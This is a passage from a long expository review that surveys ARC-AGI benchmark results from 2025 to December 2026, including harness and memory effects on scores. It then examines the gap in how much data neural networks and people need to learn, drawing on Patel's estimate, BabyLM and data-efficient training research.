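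The released version of o3 scored about 3 per cent or less. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. The best entry scored 24.03 per cent and cost about $0.20 per puzzle. The winning team, NVARC, generated many artificial puzzles, trained its system on them, and then used test-time training. Competitors had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, so they could not use the largest commercial models.

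Without those limits, systems scored higher but cost much more to run. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that in late 2025 a system from the company Poetiq scored 54 per cent at $30.57 per puzzle, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45 per cent at $77.16. Poetiq built its system around other companies' models.

ARC Prize (2025) saw "refinement loops" as the theme of that year. In such a loop, a system proposes a solution, checks it, and uses the errors to improve it. ARC suits this method because the system can test a program on the examples before it answers. If the program fails on any of them, the system can discard or repair it. A program that passes every example may still be wrong about the new grid. One prizewinner, SOAR, has a language model write programs in this way and then fine-tunes the model on the record of its search. It solved up to 52 per cent of ARC-AGI-1.

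### Very small networks

Other work from 2025 and 2026 cut prior training instead. ARC Prize gave its first prize for papers in 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the model that Akyürek and colleagues used. The network keeps a draft answer *y* and a set of working notes *z* for each puzzle *x*, and applies the same small network *f* again and again:

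z ← f(x, y, z), repeated several times, then y ← f(y, z)

Training rewards the network for improving its draft at each round. Repeating the rounds gives the network many steps of computation with few weights. The network scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC, the third-prize winner, was not pretrained. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and searches for the shortest description of the grids, on the principle that the right answer makes the whole puzzle easiest to describe. It scored 20 to 34 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

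Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It trained on the public puzzles and on the examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not on the evaluation answers. Each puzzle had its own list of learned numbers, which determined the rule the network applied, and all puzzles shared the other weights. The network scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so the evaluation tested whether the network could combine familiar concepts after learning from little data.

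Case and Danger used no neural networks. Their system, AlexNot, evolves short programs that compress the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with NVARC's networks, it scored 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

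### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to find out by acting what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

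The score depends on efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of actions a system uses on each level with a baseline from people who were new to the game. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score only 48 per cent.

The best of the leading models scored 0.51 per cent at the launch, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two models released soon afterwards. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent.

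OpenAI's engineers found this odd because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each action, and the official harness deleted that reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

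The engineers changed two settings. They kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and instead of deleting old material they used "compaction", which summarises the model's history when it gets too long. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The engineers did not change the weights or give the model hints about the games. OpenAI had an interest in a better score and did not report separate results for the two settings, but the explanation is convincing, since nobody could learn a game well while forgetting every conclusion after each move.

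The higher figure does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than its main rival, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 had just scored 30.2 per cent on the official test, whose games are not public, while GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8 per cent. Chollet accepted general settings that any customer can use but ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

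Custom harnesses raised scores even further. Zeng and colleagues built one in which a model writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against everything observed so far, and uses it to plan moves. With Claude models it reached about 99 per cent on the public games, after the games with weaker results were rerun with a stronger model. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which every batch of actions comes with a prediction to check. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 85.1 per cent, though with a different budget. NVIDIA (2026) also reported a rise from 30 to 100 per cent for Claude Opus 5 inside another of its systems. In each case the model could do far more with a harness than without one, but people had supplied the method of forming and testing hypotheses. The SCAN results for GPT-3 were ambiguous in the same way, because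 the prompt showed the model how to break up a command.

### GPT-6 Astra

The next OpenAI model did not need such a method. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, compares two harnesses on the non-public games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction.

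| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort levels. At the same level, the adapter added 36 to 60 points. More effort raised scores considerably under the standard harness but barely changed them with the adapter. Perhaps extra reasoning on each move partly made up for what the model had lost since the previous move. More effort also lowered the total cost, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

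Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. This reverses one of the clearest results in favour of people, the Atari study of 2017, in which people took minutes to overtake a network that had played for more than 100 hours. The comparison counts only actions, not the large amount of reasoning Astra did between them.

Astra's notes also show that it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a compact shorthand for the state of the board, which it used to plan. Zeng and colleagues had forced their models to work in much the same way, but Astra did so unprompted. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have recognised the method, because the model represents a game with symbols that keep their meaning from one situation to the next. However, the symbols are written out in text, so they show what a trained network can do with a notation, not how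 its weights store a rule.

### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03 for the best entry of 2025. Three other teams passed 85 per cent, the target that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* had set. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. All the winning systems ran offline, and their code is public.

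*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems in detail. The system uses an openly available Chinese language model with 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed, partly by removing some of its components and storing most of the rest at three bits per weight. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model work separately. Each writes a program for the puzzle, runs it on the examples and corrects it, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, running on four modest graphics cards with a twelve-hour limit.

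For ARC-AGI-3, Frieder's agents try a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules. They write the confirmed rules, the rejected ideas and any useful scripts into files, which remain available when the model's input fills up. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so all learning during a game takes place in these files and in the model's input. This version scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. Frieder credits many small choices in design and training rather than any single component. One of the selected entries in each track also used weights improved by reinforcement learning on the agents' earlier work.

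This method largely resembles the program searches of 2020, since both look for a program that reproduces the examples. The 2020 searches tried sequences of operations more or less blindly, while a language model proposes a few plausible programs and learns from their errors. The search no longer has to cover ten billion combinations because the model has learned in training which ones are worth trying.

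On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56 per cent, and the separate grand prize for that test went unclaimed. Among commercial models, the effect of memory was still large:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The first prize for papers went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, who also worked on memory. Their system keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search that record with code.

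### What the systems had learned beforehand

These results show that systems based on deep networks can work out an unfamiliar abstract rule from a few examples. The puzzles and games were hidden, their rules differed, and the answers had to be exact. One lucky shortcut would not be enough to finish a whole game in fewer moves than most people need.

Chollet's definition of intelligence divides skill by priors and experience. A pretrained model has a great deal of both, including what it learned from text about geometry, games and programming, and its developers may also have trained it on similar puzzles. Pretraining belongs in the denominator whether it counts as priors or as experience. The ARC score measures skill, and the only experience it accounts for is the few examples in each puzzle. Systems with less training give some idea of how much the earlier learning contributes.

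| System | Training before the test puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | None | 4% |
| Vakde's transformer | None, but it learns from the public puzzles alongside the test examples | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Puzzles of the same kind | 8% |
| Network with 76 million weights | Trained from scratch | 35.69% |
| Frieder's coding agents | A large pretrained language model | 87.22% |

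The scores come from different sets of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so small differences in score mean little. The systems also differ in design and computing power, but the large differences in score still suggest that most of the success depends on what a system learned before it saw the puzzle. People also bring years of experience to their first ARC puzzle.

The most interesting exception is the network with 76 million weights that Faisal mentions among the 2026 results. It is less than a two-thousandth of the size of Frieder's model, yet it scored higher on the public leaderboard than the 2025 winner had on the private puzzles. A moderate score therefore does not require general knowledge from text. But a network can still be trained from scratch on a lot of data, because developers can generate unlimited artificial puzzles, as NVARC did in 2025.

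## How much data networks need compared with people, 2023 to December 2026

Most of the systems that did well on ARC started from a language model trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure and explain this difference, and to train models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears.

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, made a much-discussed estimate in June. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 15 waking hours a day, 18 years would give

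18 × 365 × 15 × 2,000 ≈ 197 million words

which is close to the 200 million tokens in the essay. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and Patel called the gap "close to a million fold". That is the top of the range. For an adult, a ratio of a million requires a model that trained on 200 trillion tokens, while 10 trillion gives a ratio of 50,000.

The table treats a word as one token and shows how many times more data the model gets.

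| Learner | Data | Model with 10 trillion tokens | Model with 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler starting to form sentences | 10–30 million words | 330,000 to 1 million | 3.3 to 10 million |
| Child of 12 | 100 million words | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Adult | 200 million words | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Adult, including the senses | 10–100 billion tokens | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

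The toddler figure comes from Michael C. Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) covers his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. The figure for 12-year-olds comes from *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong. The last row uses Patel's rough estimate of how much data the senses add.

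### Senses, evolution and breadth

The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A child hears words while seeing, touching and moving, and by the essay's estimate this stream contains at least as many tokens as a leading model's training text, which eliminates the gap. By Patel's estimate of the same stream, models still use at least 100 times as much data as a child. The estimates differ because sensory data is very repetitive, and nobody knows how much of it to count as new.

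People born blind are evidence against the sensory explanation. In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes estimated that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the data that reaches the brain, yet people without it are just as capable except where sight itself matters. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Similarly, a paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025) found that small models trained on pictures as well as text did worse on tests of language alone. Vision therefore probably explains less of the gap in language than its share of the data suggests, although blind people still learn by touching things and acting on them.

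Evolution might have done part of the training in advance. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying two bits, so it holds about 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is too high.) Leading models take up terabytes, so the genome can't contain anything like their weights. It could still contain a learning procedure, drives such as curiosity, and some inductive biases. A little information of this kind can greatly reduce the data needed for learning, as it does in convolutional networks, whose wiring treats all positions alike.

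In Patel's 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, said that evolution could explain why people see and move so well, because their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever concluded that people may have a better way of learning. The argument is suggestive, but a new skill can draw on old abilities, such as planning or keeping track of objects.

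A model also knows far more than any one person. A hundred trillion tokens is as much language as 500,000 adults have encountered in their lives, and some of it taught the model facts that no single adult knows. This breadth explains why a model has read so much, but not why each further skill takes so much data. Patel notes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice. A model with narrow knowledge can still be trained on a lot of text. LittleLearner, which read only primary-school material, trained on 88 billion tokens, about 880 times what a 12-year-old has heard, though nobody has shown that it needed them all.

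### Would a larger network need less?

Larger networks need less data to reach the same error, and the brain is very large. According to the LessWrong essay, it has about 150 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), 15 times the rumoured number of weights in one of the largest current models.

Patel's answer uses a scaling law known as Chinchilla. A model with *N* weights and *D* training tokens has the error

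L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. When a developer divides a computing budget between size and data in the best way, the size term A/N^α and the data term B/D^β stand in the ratio β to α. In an infinitely large model, the size term vanishes. The data term can then grow to equal the old sum of the two without raising the error, so the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

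(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5, which agrees with Patel's figure of roughly ten. Under this law, model size can't explain a ratio in the thousands. But the law describes models trained in the usual way on fresh text, and later experiments with small datasets showed that other training methods can follow a different curve.

### Replies to the million-fold estimate

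Some replies accept the number but dispute what it measures. *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* argues that it measures "the wrong loop". A commenter in *The sample efficiency black hole*, a Hacker News thread that crescit_eundo posted in 2026, made the similar point that the fair comparison is with in-context learning, which can work from a few examples or even one. In meta-learning terms, pretraining would be the slow outer loop, which corresponds to evolution and childhood in people, and learning from the prompt would be the inner loop.

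The ARC results support this reply for new rules made of familiar concepts. The reply is weaker for skills a model must keep after the prompt is gone. The commenter also conceded that models use long inputs imperfectly. If in-context learning were enough for most jobs, companies would have little reason to pay for so many expert examples.

Driving shows how hard it is to compare networks with people fairly. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Even counting the teenager's previous 16 years as relevant experience, Patel finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data. The reply in the LessWrong essay is that a driving network has to fit in the car's computer, so it is much smaller than a brain. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which holds at most 32 billion weights at half a byte each, or one weight for every 4,700 synapses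 in a brain.

Byrnes was not persuaded, and argued that no existing general-purpose learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Neither could cite an experiment that settles the question.

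### Training on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best language model they can on a fixed number of words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the two main tracks, with limits of 10 million and 100 million words. These are roughly the numbers of words a child has heard by ages 3 and 12. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

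The amount of text is realistic, but the content was less realistic at first. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the first year's text resembled what children hear or read, and much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

Many entrants tried curriculum learning, which orders the training examples, usually from easy to hard. In the 2025 round, changes to the network's design or its training objective worked better. One winner was a diffusion model, which learns to restore damaged text instead of only predicting the next word. Another was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Similarly, in the pirate experiment by Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, the order of examples helped people but not standard networks.

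BabyLM's rules require entries to be able to assign probabilities to sentences. A test built on such probabilities can check whether a model identifies the grammatical sentence in a pair, but it doesn't require the model to produce sensible sentences. Wilkins quotes Frank making a harsher comparison, that toddlers produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator". GPT-2 dates from 2019, so newer methods might do better with the same text.

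On some grammar, models still fall far short of children, even when they only have to choose between options. Transformers that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues trained on 100 million words of child-like text did hardly better than guessing on certain questions. Children approaching six mostly form these questions correctly, after hearing about half as many words.

### People and networks learning the same pictures

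Image recognition allows a closer comparison, because experimenters can show people and networks the same pictures. *Immediate generalisation in humans but a generalisation lag in deep neural networks* (2024) matched people and networks on starting point, available images and feedback, and tested them on new images throughout training. In that study, the networks' accuracy for a given amount of data was comparable to people's, and sometimes higher.

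The networks, though, at first improved only on the training images and got better at new ones later, while people improved on both together. The similar amounts of data they needed overall count against the idea that networks always need vastly more data than people for a new task, once both have a comparable start. The networks' lag on new images suggests that they still learn differently from people. It resembles, on a smaller scale, the delayed generalisation that Murty and colleagues saw in grammar.

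### Using computation to save data

Developers had little reason to use text sparingly while the internet supplied plenty of it, but that is changing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold a year while text on the web grows by 3 per cent. They therefore asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. Their dataset had 200 million tokens, the same number Patel gives for a person's first 18 years.

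The obvious approach is to train larger models and go through the text many times. It soon stopped working, because the models began to fit details of the training text that did not help with new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues corrected this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models were always better, and the error followed

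L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where *N* is in billions of weights. The formula gives 3.60 for 300 million weights and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. However large the model, the error would never fall below 3.43.

Kim and colleagues reached a lower error with an ensemble, training several models on the same text from different random starts and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three models, each with 300 million weights, beat the 3.43 limit. With unlimited models, the error would approach 3.34, or 3.27 if each model trained for longer with less weight decay. The ensemble probably does better because each model picks up different useful features of the text, and the average can draw on all of them.

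Extrapolating the fitted curves suggests that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data as a large ensemble of large models to reach the same error, even if both had unlimited computing. Part of this saving is available in a small model, since a single model with 300 million weights, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. On mathematical text, an ensemble given 4 billion tokens outperformed ordinary training on 73 billion.

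In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion weights each, 18 billion in total, learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. Halfway through training, the developers began to run ten of each model's 30 layers several times in a row, which adds computation without adding weights.

The Atari video game network in the 2017 study by Tsividis and colleagues had played for up to 920 hours, whereas EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that the LessWrong essay describes, gets about two hours per game. It learns to predict how the game will respond and plans with those predictions. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human benchmark, its median score was 1.29. It still did badly in games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore for a long time. Byrnes objected that practice in a simulation is still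 practice, so such a system may need little real data without learning as people do.

These savings are large for machine learning but small compared with the gap between networks and people. A tenfold improvement would still leave a ratio of 50,000 at 5,000. It is also uncertain how much of the savings would carry over to training on trillions of tokens, although Kim and colleagues' curves predict that the advantage persists as datasets grow.

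### Learning structure before language

Researchers have also tried to give a network useful inductive biases before training it on text. They first train it on data with abstract structure but no words, such as music, artificial grammars or cellular automata (grids whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule).

The LessWrong essay reports results from Lee and colleagues (2026), who generated each training sequence from a different automaton rule. To predict the next cells, the network had to work out the rule from the sequence so far. They discarded sequences that were too regular or too chaotic, judged by compressed file size. After training on about 160 million tokens of these sequences, a language model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and its final perplexity was up to 6 per cent lower. Training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text helped less. Most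 of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention weights before the language stage, so the network had probably learned a general way of using context.

*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) applies this approach to models that learn several languages and examines whether the same structural data helps with all of them. If it does, the transfer would depend on something languages share. This could matter most for languages with little written text.

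A model can also make new training text from existing text. The LessWrong essay summarises one such method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in which a model learns to turn one document into another on a related subject, then generates many more documents for training. This recovered up to about 60 per cent of the gain from having 20 times as much original text.

### Better data or better learning?

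The large improvement in leading models between 2019 and 2025 doesn't mean they learned more from each example. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of training recipes from the effect of data. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year and trained small models on different combinations of the two.

By 2025, better text alone had reduced the computing a model needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12 compared with 2019. Better training recipes alone had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were largely independent, so their combined reduction was about 44-fold. Most of the measured progress therefore came from choosing and cleaning the text, which fits Patel's suspicion that the learning procedure has not become much more efficient. This evidence is indirect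 because the experiment measured reductions in computing rather than in data. Patel and Han also warn that small models benefit most from clean text, and that better recipes made it possible to train much larger models at all.

The comparison may have changed in 2026. That November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the token that came next. The models were tested on OpenAI's own program code.

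Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under scaling laws, the decline should slow, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of data.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then two years of research and a larger computing budget took effect together. This explanation is more ordinary than the natural inference that OpenAI found a much better way to learn from text. The data are consistent with it, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern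 that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it himself.

A curve of error against date isn't enough to choose between these explanations, because it doesn't show how much text each model was trained on. It also leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) pointed out this second limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, when he published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December. According to Patel, much of the expensive expert data is used in that later stage of training.

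### Does the gap matter?

In the 2025 interview, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because whatever made that student learn so fast will help with other work too. Sutskever used the comparison to explain why models did so well on tests but made odd mistakes in practice, such as bringing back one bug while fixing another.

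The counterargument is largely economic, and Patel makes it himself. It wouldn't be worth training a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before they could program, but a developer can train a model on that code once and spread the cost over billions of uses. If a job consists mostly of common tasks, the developer can collect enough examples of them, and it matters little that a person would need fewer.

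Results since the interview favour this view in fields with plenty of data or answers that a computer can check. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics when log-perplexity reached about 0.76. Any weaknesses the models had as learners did not prevent this original work.

The gap matters more where data is scarce. Patel's example is robotics. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to handle complex, open-ended tasks. The gap may also matter more in jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems, since nobody can collect examples of them in advance. It could matter for language models too if developers run short of good text. Patel and Han did not test whether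 AI-written text can make up for a shortage.

AI companies hope to avoid the problem by automating AI research and having the automated researchers find a way for models to learn from less data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a lack of data would slow this process but not stop it. Patel leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently can make the remaining discoveries. Some of the work should suit them, because a researcher can test a new text collection by training a small model on it and measuring the result.
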